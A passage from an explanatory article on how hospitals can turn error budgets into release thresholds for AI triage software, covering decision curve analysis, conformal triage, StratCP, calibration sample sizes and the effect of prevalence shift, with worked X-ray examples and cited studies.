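*L* should include only the harm that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the cutoff would be 5%. By the same logic, missing a disease that doctors can treat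 well does more harm than missing one they can do little about, even if the second is deadlier.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose the clinician catches only a share *s* of the disease they review. Releasing a patient still has an expected cost of *pL*. Sending the patient for review costs *c*, plus (1 − *s*)*pL* for the disease that the clinician overlooks. Release is cheaper when *spL* is less than *c*, so the rule becomes:

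Release if p < c / (s × L)

With a miss worth 100 reviews and a clinician who catches 80% of disease, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Clinicians also raise false alarms, which lead to needless scans and biopsies. If they wrongly call a share *f* of healthy patients ill, and each false alarm does harm *h*, the rule is:

Release if p < (c + f × h) / (s × L + f × h)

If *f* is 5% and a false alarm is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold rises again, to about 1.9%. An unreliable reviewer is therefore a reason to release more patients without review, because each review is worth less. The calculation assumes that the clinician is equally likely to catch every case of disease, which is doubtful near the threshold. The software gave abnormal images there a low score, perhaps because the abnormality is faint and so also hard for the clinician to see.

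### The last patients released

In the example of 10,000 X-rays, suppose a hospital considers one miss as bad as 100 extra reviews. Moving from point A to point B saves 1,840 reviews but adds 80 misses, which the hospital counts as equivalent to 8,000 reviews. By that valuation, releasing cases without review is worthwhile only if fewer than 1% of them are misses. The error rate is well above that threshold, at 2.4% among all cases released at point B and 4.3% among those added by the move.

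An average error rate can mislead even when it is below the threshold. Suppose a miss is worth only 30 reviews, which puts the threshold at 3.3%. Point B then passes on average, and the hospital is better off with it than with no software. But it would be better off still at point A, because the error rate among the extra patients released at point B is above 3.3%. The decision should therefore rest on the *marginal* error rate, which is the rate among the patients who would be added if the software released slightly more.

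The table shows the number of reviews saved at each point, minus a penalty for the additional undetected disease. All figures are relative to having radiologists read every X-ray.

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | A, perfect reviewer | B, perfect reviewer | A, reviewer catches 80% | B, reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1,740 | −15,900 | −940 | −11,900 |
| 100 | +260 | −5,900 | +660 | −3,900 |
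| 30 | +1,660 | +1,100 | +1,780 | +1,700 |
| 20 | +1,860 | +2,100 | +1,940 | +2,500 |

The right-hand columns look better because radiologists who catch 80% of abnormalities would have overlooked some of the abnormal X-rays the software released anyway. Without software, they overlook 400 of the 2,000 abnormal X-rays. At point A, the software releases 20 and the radiologists overlook 396 of the other 1,980, so 416 go undetected, only 16 more than without software. At point B, the total is 480.

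Radiologists' misses account for most of the harm in those totals. Halving the software's misses at point A, from 20 to 10, would cut the total by eight. Raising the radiologists' sensitivity from 80% to 81% would cut it by about 20, to 396, which is fewer than with no software. If the time saved on 2,260 X-rays let radiologists read the rest slightly better, release could reduce the number of undetected abnormalities. A one-point drop in their sensitivity would instead do more harm than all the software's misses. An error budget that covers only released cases would not include either change.

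### Net benefit

Doctors who disagree about the cost of a miss can still compare systems. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that repeats the comparison across a range of thresholds. At each one it calculates the *net benefit*:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here *w* is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive, and it equals the odds at the threshold probability. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. In their hypothetical study, with a prevalence of 10%, using a prediction model at that threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies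 per 100 men without missing a cancer.

For the X-rays, a radiologist's review takes the place of the biopsy. At a threshold of 1%, *w* is 1/99. Reviewing everyone has a net benefit of 0.1919, point A has 0.1922 and point B has 0.1860. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so point A is worth as much as finding 1,922 abnormal X-rays in 10,000 with no wasted reviews. Its small lead over reviewing everyone is equivalent to the 260 reviews in the table.

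A full decision curve for this hospital would show that reviewing everyone is best at thresholds below about 0.9%, point A is best from there to 4.3%, and point B is better than A above that. Equivalently, point A is best for anyone who considers a miss as bad as 23 to 113 reviews. Two doctors who put the figure at 40 and 100 would therefore both choose point A.

Fortunately, the method needs only the ratio of the two harms. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, describes the underlying profit and loss as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues respond to a similar worry by arguing that nobody can use a model to make decisions without some threshold, because a predicted risk of 40% is useless if nobody knows whether that is high or low.

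Net benefit also penalizes predicted risks that are wrong in absolute terms. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change the ranking of patients or the area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarms. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed.

### Counting the clinician's errors too

The ordinary risk–coverage curve ignores what happens to deferred cases, so it can make a system look best when it defers nearly everything. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, plot the errors of both parties instead. At coverage τ:

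Joint risk(τ) = errors by the AI + errors by the humans, as a share of all cases

The combined error rate of the AI and the clinicians can be plotted against coverage, the share of cases the AI settles without review. At full coverage it is the AI's own error rate, and at zero coverage it is the clinicians'. If the AI's confidence is uninformative, the curve between those ends is a straight line. If the AI defers the cases that clinicians handle better, the curve dips below both ends.

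Konuk and colleagues tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each patient, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed the diagnosis. Every combination of AI and doctors did better than either alone at its best setting. On images from types of ultrasound machine absent from the AI's training data, the combination used 75% less of the doctors' time and scored about 4% higher than either alone on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Past a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse.

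At hospitals absent from the training data, the deferral setting that had worked best in validation sent too few cases to doctors, although the AI and doctors together still outperformed either alone. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised a more basic difficulty. The curve requires a human assessment of every test case, including those the software would have settled, and few hospitals have such a complete set.

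A joint curve that counts all errors equally can also lead to the wrong choice for rule-out triage. Suppose the radiologists in the X-ray example catch 80% of abnormalities and wrongly call 5% of normal X-rays abnormal. Without software, they make 400 misses and 400 false alarms, or 800 errors. The total falls to 704 at point A and 680 at point B, because normal X-rays that nobody reads cause no false alarms. Point B has the fewest errors but the most missed abnormalities. If a miss counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as ten, point A is the best of the three options and point B is worse than having no software.

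### Setting targets for a gray zone

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) presents SA-ROC, a framework that lets hospitals either set targets or assign relative weights to missed cases and clinicians' time. It divides a model's scores into three zones. The software releases patients in the lowest zone and flags those in the highest, and clinicians review the *gray zone* in the middle.

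Under the first option, a hospital sets a minimum negative predictive value for releases and a minimum positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) for flags. The method then tries every score in the hospital's data as a cutoff and makes each zone as large as its target allows. A hospital can also fix one target and the share of cases its clinicians can review, then find the highest achievable value for the other target.

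The second option extends the cost calculation to include flags. It assigns a value to each of five outcomes: a correct flag, a correct release, a false alarm, a miss and a deferral. The method multiplies each value by the number of cases with that outcome and selects the pair of cutoffs with the highest total.

Kim and colleagues applied the framework to two FDA-cleared mammography products, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first product ranked the images better overall on the usual measure, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarms (0.928, compared with 0.882 for the second). But when Kim and colleagues required a negative predictive value of 100%, the first product could release only 167 mammograms and the second 290, so the first would have saved much less work.

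That result depends on very few images. With a target of 100%, the single lowest-scoring cancer determines where the release zone ends, and the next thousand mammograms might include a cancer that scores lower. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs this strict are based on sparse data and may be unstable.

A target for negative predictive value also limits an average, so it does not control the marginal error. If the hospital in the X-ray example demanded 97.5%, point B would pass at 97.6%, even though 4.3% of the last 1,840 X-rays released are abnormal. Low prevalence causes a worse problem. Kim and colleagues' simulations went down to a prevalence of 1%, far below the 40% in their dataset. At 1%, releasing every patient gives a negative predictive value of exactly 99%, so a hospital with a 99% target would permit the software to release everyone with cancer.

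Assigning values to outcomes avoids this but can hide odd assumptions. Kim and colleagues describe a "strictly non-negligent" policy, under which missing a cancer is unacceptable, and report that the best strategy for the first product is to release no mammograms. Yet the product could have released 167 of them without missing a cancer. Releasing none can be optimal only if the chosen values made a correct release worth no more than a deferral, which means they gave no value to the radiologist's time.

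### Severity and delay

These calculations treat every miss as equally harmful, although the harm varies enormously. Suppose missing a tumor is as bad as spending time on 1,000 reviews, and missing a healed rib fracture is as bad as spending time on five. If an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing only an old fracture, the expected harm of releasing it unreviewed equals half a review. That is less than the one review needed to check it, so the software should release it. If another has a 0.2% chance of showing a tumor, the expected harm equals two reviews, so it should go to a radiologist. Software that gives a single score for "abnormal" would wrongly rank the first X-ray above the second. It should instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, multiply each probability by the harm of missing that condition, and add the results.

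Developers can also build severity into training. *Risk-Calibrated Learning (2026)* reports that, on a set of skin images, one such method cut the errors the paper classes as fatal from 121 to 56 while false alarms rose from 176 to 252. Almost anyone would accept 76 more false alarms for 65 fewer fatal errors. But the extra work can't always be negligible next to a missed diagnosis, because a second look takes a clinician away from someone else, and avoiding the next 65 fatal errors might add thousands of false alarms. The paper calls the work negligible because it assumes a second look costs only money.

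Experts have trouble agreeing on what counts as harm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route (2026)*, an audit of AI systems that make a series of decisions during a hospital stay, calls harm "a contested clinical judgement" and adjusts its main figures to physicians' ratings. Among cases where the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it made a potentially unsafe decision along the way in 55.2% and an unacceptable one in 24.8%. An error budget that counts only wrong final diagnoses would treat all of these cases as successes.

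Delay changes the prices on both sides. A missed collapsed lung can kill within hours, while a slow-growing nodule may do little harm before the next scan. The value of a saved review depends on the queue. In the queue that Mastrianni and colleagues modeled, with a radiologist busy 80% of the time, patients wait 120 minutes on average. By the same formula, releasing 22.6% of the images, as at point A, would cut the wait to about 49 minutes. Releasing 41%, as at point B, would cut it to about 27. (This assumes that the released images would have taken as long to read as the others, which probably overstates the gain.)

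The first 2,260 releases shorten the wait by 71 minutes. The next 1,840 shorten it by only 22 more and have a higher error rate. Assigning the same value to every avoided review therefore makes the later releases look better than they are. It also understates the case for release in an overloaded department. If the radiologist were busy 95% of the time, the wait would be 570 minutes without software and 83 at point A.

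### One budget for unequal groups

A hospital can meet its overall budget while one group of patients bears most of the misses, as women did with the ECG model in Europe. The remedy depends on the cause. If the scores understate women's risk, so that a score of 1% corresponds to a 3% risk, correcting the scores fixes the problem. If the software is poor at distinguishing ill women from healthy ones, the hospital has to lower the release threshold for women and have radiologists read more of their X-rays. Women would then get more human attention but might wait longer for a result.

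The hospital must also decide which error rate should be equal across patient groups. If the disease is rarer in one group than in another, a single operating point can give both groups the same miss rate but different released-case error rates, as it did for the hospital and the screening clinic. To make the released-case error rates equal, the hospital would have to release more patients from the group with less disease, and so miss a larger share of that group's ill patients.

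The cost-ratio rule applies the same probability threshold to everyone, so two patients with the same risk get the same treatment. This is a reasonable idea of fairness, and it directs clinicians' time to where they will find the most disease. But an ill patient from a group in which the disease is rare, or looks unusual on a scan, is more likely to go home undiagnosed.

Adding the clinician's sensitivity to the rule can make matters worse. Suppose radiologists catch 90% of abnormalities in one group and 60% in another. If a miss counts as much as 100 reviews, the hospital would skip review when the probability of an abnormality is below 1.1% in the first group and 1.7% in the second. It would therefore release more patients without review from the group its radiologists already serve worst. The arithmetic is correct because a review helps those patients less, but the formula treats the radiologists'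 sensitivity as fixed, and it may be better to improve the reviews.

### Who sets the price

In ordinary practice, the weight given to a missed case can vary from patient to patient. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger man with school-age children, who is eager to find any lethal cancer early, with an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help him. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the threshold formula to represent how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. They note that doctors have made little use of the original model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. One explanation they mention is that people don't simply maximize expected benefit and may, for example, try to avoid regret.

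Automated release usually applies one threshold to everyone, and patients may never learn that there was a choice. The hospital gets the saved time, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss, so a hospital that counted only its own costs, such as lawsuits, would give a miss too little weight. Patients asked about their own X-ray might give a miss a very high weight, since they don't see the longer queue that results. Kim and colleagues leave the targets to clinicians but suggest that experts agree on benchmark values, partly because regulators can't easily compare products tested against different targets.

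Some methods cap the workload instead of requiring a hospital to state how many extra reviews it would accept to avoid one miss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown (2018)* describes an earlier method that minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases under a limit, and proposes a version with two such limits that is meant to reduce reliance on cost figures. This suits a hospital that knows how many X-rays its radiologists can read but not how to weigh a miss against their time. The cap still implies a tradeoff between misses and reviews. If the radiologists can read only 5,900 of the 10,000 X-rays, the hospital is at point B and accepts one more miss for every 23 reviews it saves, whether or not anyone there would have agreed to that rate.

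## From an error budget to a release threshold

An error budget limits how often triage software may be wrong, but the software only gives each patient a score. To turn the budget into a score threshold, a hospital needs *calibration* patients, whose scores and true diagnoses it already has. It looks for the highest threshold that would have kept errors within the budget if every calibration patient scoring below it had been released without review. How far the hospital can trust that threshold depends mostly on how many calibration patients were ill and how closely the calibration group resembles later patients.

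### Reading the threshold off past cases

The obvious method is to sort the calibration patients by score and raise the threshold until the error rate among those below it reaches the budget. If the budget is 1% of released patients, the hospital would use the highest threshold that would have missed no more than 1% of the calibration patients it released.

This method exceeds the error budget, partly because a small sample can understate the error rate by chance. Suppose a threshold has a true released-case error rate of 2%, twice the budget. About 40% of the time, a sample of 100 released cases would contain at most one miss, and the hospital would conclude that the threshold was safe. The problem gets worse when the hospital tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the highest one that passes, because this favors thresholds that passed by luck.

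Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a chosen threshold exceeds its error budget on new cases. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% budget, this happened in 49% to 73% of trials. On real data, which consisted of machinery recordings and a mix of real and AI-generated images, it happened in up to 68% of trials. None of the data was medical, but a hospital searching for a threshold would also risk choosing one that met the budget only by luck.

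The remedy is to compare the budget with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. For errors that either happen or don't, the usual choice is the exact binomial bound, which is the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, thresholds chosen this way always kept the error rate within the budget, but they let the AI settle far fewer cases. When 10% of all cases were errors and the budget was 5%, the AI settled 85% of cases using the observed error rate and under 1% using the exact bound. With a 10% budget, the figures were 98% and 55%.

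*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* also uses a confidence bound, and finds the threshold by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This search needs care because the error rate among released cases can fall as the threshold rises. For example, if the next ten patients above the threshold are all healthy, releasing them lowers the rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops separate theory for error rates that behave like this. The miss rate is simpler because releasing more patients can never lower it.

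### When no misses turn up

The bound is easiest to calculate when the hospital has checked a number of releases and found no misses. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a hospital checks *n* releases and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and advise using it when *n* is above 30. A limit of 1% requires 299 checked releases without a miss, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. One miss raises the number for the 1% limit to 473, and two misses raise it to 628.

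Software that meets the limit can easily fail this test. At point A in the X-ray example, the true released-case error rate is 0.9%, which is within a 1% budget. Yet a sample of 299 releases would contain no misses only about 7% of the time. Software with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. To pass reliably at this sample size, software needs an error rate many times lower than the budget allows.

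The 299 cases must also come from the group the budget covers. If the budget applies to released patients, all 299 must be patients the software would release. At point A the software releases 22.6% of patients, so the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for about 1,320 X-rays. If the budget is a miss rate of 1%, the 299 must be abnormal X-rays, and the software must release none of them. To find that many, the hospital would have to label about 1,500 X-rays at 20% prevalence and about 6,000 at the screening clinic, where prevalence is 5%.

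The ceiling from this rule is often far above the most likely value. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such bounds as cautious estimates can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a hospital that considers one miss as bad as 100 reviews, and has found no misses in 300 releases, might enter the ceiling of 1% into the cost calculation and conclude that releasing patients only breaks even. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known about the likely rate and updating it with the new data. This suits the cost calculation, which needs a best estimate, but the ceiling is safer for the error budget, which is meant to protect against an unlucky sample.

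These numbers hold only if the hospital chose one threshold before looking at the calibration data. If it tests 200 thresholds on the same data, each has a chance of passing by luck, so the standard correction divides the allowed risk of a mistake by 200. With an error budget of 10% and 90% confidence, a single threshold needs 22 accepted cases without an error. Zhou and Wang calculate that each of 200 candidate thresholds would need 73.

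### Conformal triage

*Learn then Test* (2021) is a general method for choosing a model's settings by testing each candidate against a limit on error. When a model can decline to answer, the method counts errors only among the cases the model answers and applies the exact binomial bound. In 2024, researchers adapted this into *conformal triage*, which divides patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and tested it on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital.

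They started with an existing AI model that estimates the probability of an abnormality in each slice of a scan, and combined these probabilities into one score per patient. The hospital then limits both the released-case error rate and the share of healthy patients in the high-risk group, as in Kim and colleagues' SA-ROC framework.

Next, the hospital collects recent scans of its own with known diagnoses and tests a grid of possible cutoffs. For each cutoff, it counts the ill patients who scored below it and calculates an upper bound on their share. It chooses a release cutoff whose bound is within the limit, then does the same from the top of the scale to find a cutoff for flags. The software defers patients who score between the two cutoffs.

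The method works with any model and requires no retraining, but it can't make a weak model useful. If the scores barely separate ill patients from healthy ones, nearly everyone ends up in the uncertain group.

The researchers took the diagnoses for 9,122 consecutive scans from radiologists' written reports, using text-matching software and a neuroradiologist's check. They used 3,000 of these scans to set up the method and the rest to test it. With limits of 5% for the low-risk group and 10% for the high-risk group, the software deferred 14% of patients. An ordinary single cutoff with the same 5% limit would have raised 233 false alarms, 45% of its alarms, while conformal triage raised eight, or 5% of its alarms.

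By those percentages, the single cutoff correctly flagged about 285 patients and conformal triage only about 150, so much of the improvement probably came from moving ill patients into the uncertain group. That may be sensible, because a clinician still sees them. The 5% limit is loose for unreviewed release, since it allows one ill patient in every 20 released. The limits were illustrative, and nobody sent a patient home based on these results.

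A second set of 827 scans had more reliable diagnoses than the routine reports because a senior neuroradiologist had examined them closely. The result here was more worrying: the limit held for the high-risk group but not for the low-risk group. The researchers attribute this to abnormalities missed in the routine reports, which left some ill patients labeled healthy in the calibration data. The method's guarantee covers only agreement with the calibration labels. If those labels come from radiologists who overlook faint tumors, the hospital will count releasing a scan with a faint tumor as correct.

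The case for recalibrating at each hospital is still good. A neuroradiologist had earlier written a rule by hand that called a scan abnormal if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more. Of the patients this rule flagged, 92% had an abnormality in the set of 827 scans, but only 70% did in the larger set.

### Prediction sets and StratCP

Conformal triage is named after *conformal prediction*, which in its standard form gives each patient a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains that when there are two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", the set can contain either one alone, both, or neither. *Set coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer.

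Suppose a hospital wants set coverage of 90% and has 99 calibration patients. For each one, it records how improbable the true answer was according to the model. It ranks these values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its limit. For a new patient, the set includes every answer whose improbability is at or below that limit. If the new patient is like the others, their true answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the set.

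The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, but a hospital usually draws one and keeps using it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the difference on microscope images of colon tissue. With ten calibration images, 19% of the samples gave set coverage below 85%, against a target of 90%. With 200 images, none did. Their criticism does not generally apply to *Learn then Test*, whose guarantee accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample.

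Set coverage is also an average over all patients, so errors could be concentrated among patients whose sets contain a single answer, where doctors are most likely to act. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* addresses this with StratCP, a method that provides separate guarantees for the patients a doctor acts on and for the rest. The paper itself uses the phrase "error budget" for a limit that the user sets, and it tests the method at 5%.

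For patients acted on, StratCP controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong calls among the patients selected. It compares each new patient's confidence score with the scores of calibration patients for whom the same call would have been wrong. If few of those scored as high, the call is well supported. Suppose 200 calibration patients score above 0.9 and the call is wrong for six of them. The method adds one error as a precaution, so the estimated share of wrong calls above 0.9 is about 3.5%. StratCP selects as many patients as it can while keeping this estimate within the budget.

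StratCP gives the remaining patients prediction sets. These patients' cases are harder than average, so calibrating on all past patients would make their sets too small. StratCP instead calibrates on past patients it would also have deferred. It can also use clinical guidelines to put related diagnoses in the same set, such as neighboring stages of an eye disease, so the doctor chooses between diagnoses that lead to similar follow-up.

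The developers tested StratCP on retinal images and on slides of brain tumors, each with a 5% budget:

| Task | StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 39 eye conditions | 119.2 patients selected, 4.8% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 97.5 selected, 4.0% wrong |
| Identifying tumors with an IDH mutation | 4.6% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 9.6% wrong |
| Identifying brain tumor patients who would live at least 18 months | 95.4% right | Model's top answer: 77.7% right |

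(The patient counts include fractions because they are averages over repeated trials.) For eye conditions, both methods stayed within the budget, and StratCP selected 22% more patients. The result for IDH, a mutation doctors use to classify brain tumors, matters more because standard conformal prediction was wrong on almost twice as many selected patients as the budget allowed. A second paper, also titled *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to predictions from health records, including new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer, and reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious conditions.

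Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing some brain tumors from an ordinary stained slide, without further molecular tests, would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case of glioblastoma. They estimate savings of $12.5 million a year across the United States, assuming that roughly 7,600 cases each save this much. They list prospective trials as future work.

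A hospital could use StratCP for rule-out triage by treating "healthy" as the diagnosis to act on. The false discovery rate would then be the expected released-case error rate. A limit on this rate, like a target for negative predictive value, can be met at low prevalence even if the software releases most ill patients.

### Who bears the errors

A mathematically valid guarantee can therefore apply to the wrong quantity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this with data on people with lung cancer in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They applied a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two years to 123 patients, 28 (23%) of whom died. Its developers had trained it on a different dataset of 420 patients, 60% of whom died in that time.

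A model trained where deaths are common will usually overstate the risk where they are rarer. Li and colleagues corrected for this by moving every patient's score by the same amount, *b*:

log-odds of corrected score = log-odds of original score + b

They chose *b* so that the average score in a pilot group of 31 patients matched the share who had died. With *b* at −1.5, for example, a predicted risk of 30% would become about 9%. The correction doesn't change how the patients rank by risk.

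They then used another 31 patients to build prediction sets with a set coverage target of 90%, and tested the result on the remaining 61. A patient whose set contained only "survives" counted as released, and one whose set contained only "dies" counted as flagged. The software deferred everyone else. Li and colleagues counted flagged patients as needing human review too, since a flag takes up a clinician's time. They repeated the whole procedure with 200 random divisions of the same 123 patients.

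| Method | Human review | Patients who died, share released | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all, original scores | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| One threshold for all, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | — |

After the correction, the software released 39% of the patients who went on to die, even though the correction succeeded by the usual measures. Human review fell by more than half, and set coverage stayed above its target. Of the patients the software released, 14.8% died within two years, compared with 23% of the whole group, so being released was only mildly reassuring.

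Set coverage missed this because the share of patients whose set lacked the true answer barely changed, from about 8% before the correction to 9% after it. Before the correction, all of these patients were survivors who went to a clinician anyway, so the errors could hardly hurt them. Afterward, almost all were released patients who died, and an error could hurt them badly. They made up 39% of the 23% who died, or 8.9% of all patients.

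The guarantee allows this. If π is the share of patients who have the event and α is the allowed error, the worst case is that every error falls on those patients. Then:

Set coverage among patients with the event ≥ 1 − α / π

With α at 10% and π at 22.8%, the formula guarantees only 56%. At the screening clinic in the X-ray example, where prevalence is 5%, it guarantees nothing, because the software could give every ill patient the set "healthy" and still achieve 95% set coverage.

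The correction did no harm with a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, which gave nearly identical results before and after it. But this model released 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction.

Calibrating each outcome separately protects patients who die, because the 10% limit then applies to them alone. This reduced the share of them released without review to 1.7%, mostly by sending nearly everyone back to a clinician. A hospital would have gained almost nothing from the software, and Li and colleagues don't present it as a success. They attribute the heavy review to too few deaths in the calibration data.

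### How many confirmed cases a threshold needs

When a hospital calibrates on ill patients alone, the strictest threshold it can derive is the lowest score any of them received. The software releases only patients who score below that. With nine ill calibration patients, a tenth ill patient is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so the chance of having the lowest score, and of being released, is 1 in 10. Nine is therefore the minimum for a 10% limit on the miss rate. In general, if *n* is the number of ill calibration patients:

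1 / (n + 1) ≤ α, so n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 1% limit needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, no release threshold can satisfy the guarantee, so the method sends every patient to a clinician or flags them.

These minimums limit the miss rate only on average over possible calibration samples, the same kind of guarantee that Kladny and colleagues criticize. A hospital that sets its threshold from 99 ill patients has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%, it needs 299 ill patients, the same number as under the zero-miss rule, because both require that none of the ill patients checked be released.

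| Limit on miss rate | Ill patients needed, on average | Ill patients needed, 95% confidence | Patients to label for 95% confidence at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | about 580 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 1,180 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 59,900 |

The last column gives the number of patients who would include enough ill ones on average, so a hospital that recruits only that many could easily have too few. In Li and colleagues' audit, a calibration group of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average and had fewer than nine in 77% of the random divisions. With 40 patients the average passed nine, but 40% of the divisions still fell short. They calculate that a hospital with the same death rate would need 55 patients to have a 90% chance of at least nine deaths. The hospital also needs a second group of patients to estimate the correction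 and a third to test the final threshold, because reusing the same patients would make the software look safer than it is.

More labels would not have fixed this model. When Li and colleagues used 61 patients for calibration, nearly every division had enough deaths, but clinicians still had to review 85% of patients and the software released 6.6% of those who died. The model itself was weak. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it scored the one who died higher only 69% of the time.

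Rare diseases make the shortage of cases worse. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) test software that chooses an action for each medical image. They set limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on how often a severe case may get a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. Five clinicians endorsed these limits as reference points. The method certifies a limit only if the data support it. Otherwise it reports the observed error rate without a guarantee, and it refuses claims about specific diseases with too few cases.

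None of the three datasets had enough severe cases to support the 1% limit. Because the method compares many candidate policies, it would have needed between 918 and 1,233 severe cases with no errors, and the datasets had 65, 344 and 366. For the largest, a set of chest X-rays, choosing one candidate beforehand on separate data would have cut the requirement from 1,233 to 459, still more than the dataset had.

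At a 5% error limit, the method certified the chest X-rays and the skin images. The certificate for skin images covered severe cancers as a group. Melanoma, with 302 cases, also passed by itself. Squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, had only 42 cases. The software made no errors on them, but the upper bound on its error rate was still 21.6%. Even without the penalty for comparing many policies, the bound would have been about 7%. A hospital told only that the software had met its 5% limit for severe skin cancer would not know that there were too few cases of squamous cell carcinoma to show that the software met the limit for that cancer.

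Some researchers deal with small samples by loosening the limit. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, uses a coverage target of 80% for its prediction sets because 90% or 95% would have left too many patients with both answers in their sets. *Error Reduction in Leukemia Machine Learning Classification With Conformal Prediction* uses an error rate of 15%, the setting that gave the most patients a single answer. Both choices are reasonable for exploring a method but would be poor error budgets, because they are based on what the software can deliver rather than on how much harm an error does.

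### When new patients differ from old ones

All of these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, meaning that if the calibration patients and the new patients were shuffled together, no one could tell from the data which were which. The assumption fails if a hospital calibrates on one scanner and then installs another, or calibrates on adults and then uses the software for children. It also fails when the mix of diseases changes or doctors begin referring patients they would once have sent home.

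A change in prevalence changes the released-case error rate, as in the X-ray example, but not the miss rate, as long as ill patients look just as ill as before. A change in how the disease looks makes limits on both rates unreliable.

Software can settle fewer cases and still get a larger share of them wrong. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, software calibrated on one collection of skin images settled 32% of cases from that collection and got 2.1% of those wrong. On images from another collection, it settled only 11.5% of cases but got 7.0% of those wrong. Set coverage, the share of cases whose predicted set of diagnoses includes the correct one, fell from 90% to 84%.

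Statistical corrections for such differences can also fall short. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, tested four conformal methods on patients from a different cohort, including one method that corrects for differences between cohorts. Their set coverage was between 78% and 85%, below the target of 95%.

Zhou and Wang isolated the effect by dividing the same simulated data in two ways. When they mixed six groups at random, thresholds based on the exact bound never exceeded a 10% budget. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the thresholds exceeded the budget in 27% of trials, above the method's guaranteed maximum of 10%. In their test on AI-generated images, with a 20% budget, the software exceeded its budget every time when all three of the hardest image generators were missing from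 the calibration data, and never when at most one of them was missing.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each known group and using the strictest one reduced the failures in the simulated data from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The strictest threshold comes from the hardest group, and each group has fewer cases than the full calibration set. This method still doesn't guarantee safety for a group that was absent from the calibration data.

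The most direct solution is to recalibrate on recent local patients, which also deals with gradual drift after launch. But once the software is releasing patients, most of those it releases never get a confirmed diagnosis. If the hospital recalibrates using only the patients its clinicians reviewed, the new data will include almost none of the patients the hospital most needs to know about, those who scored below the threshold.

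## Screening images cleared without a human reader

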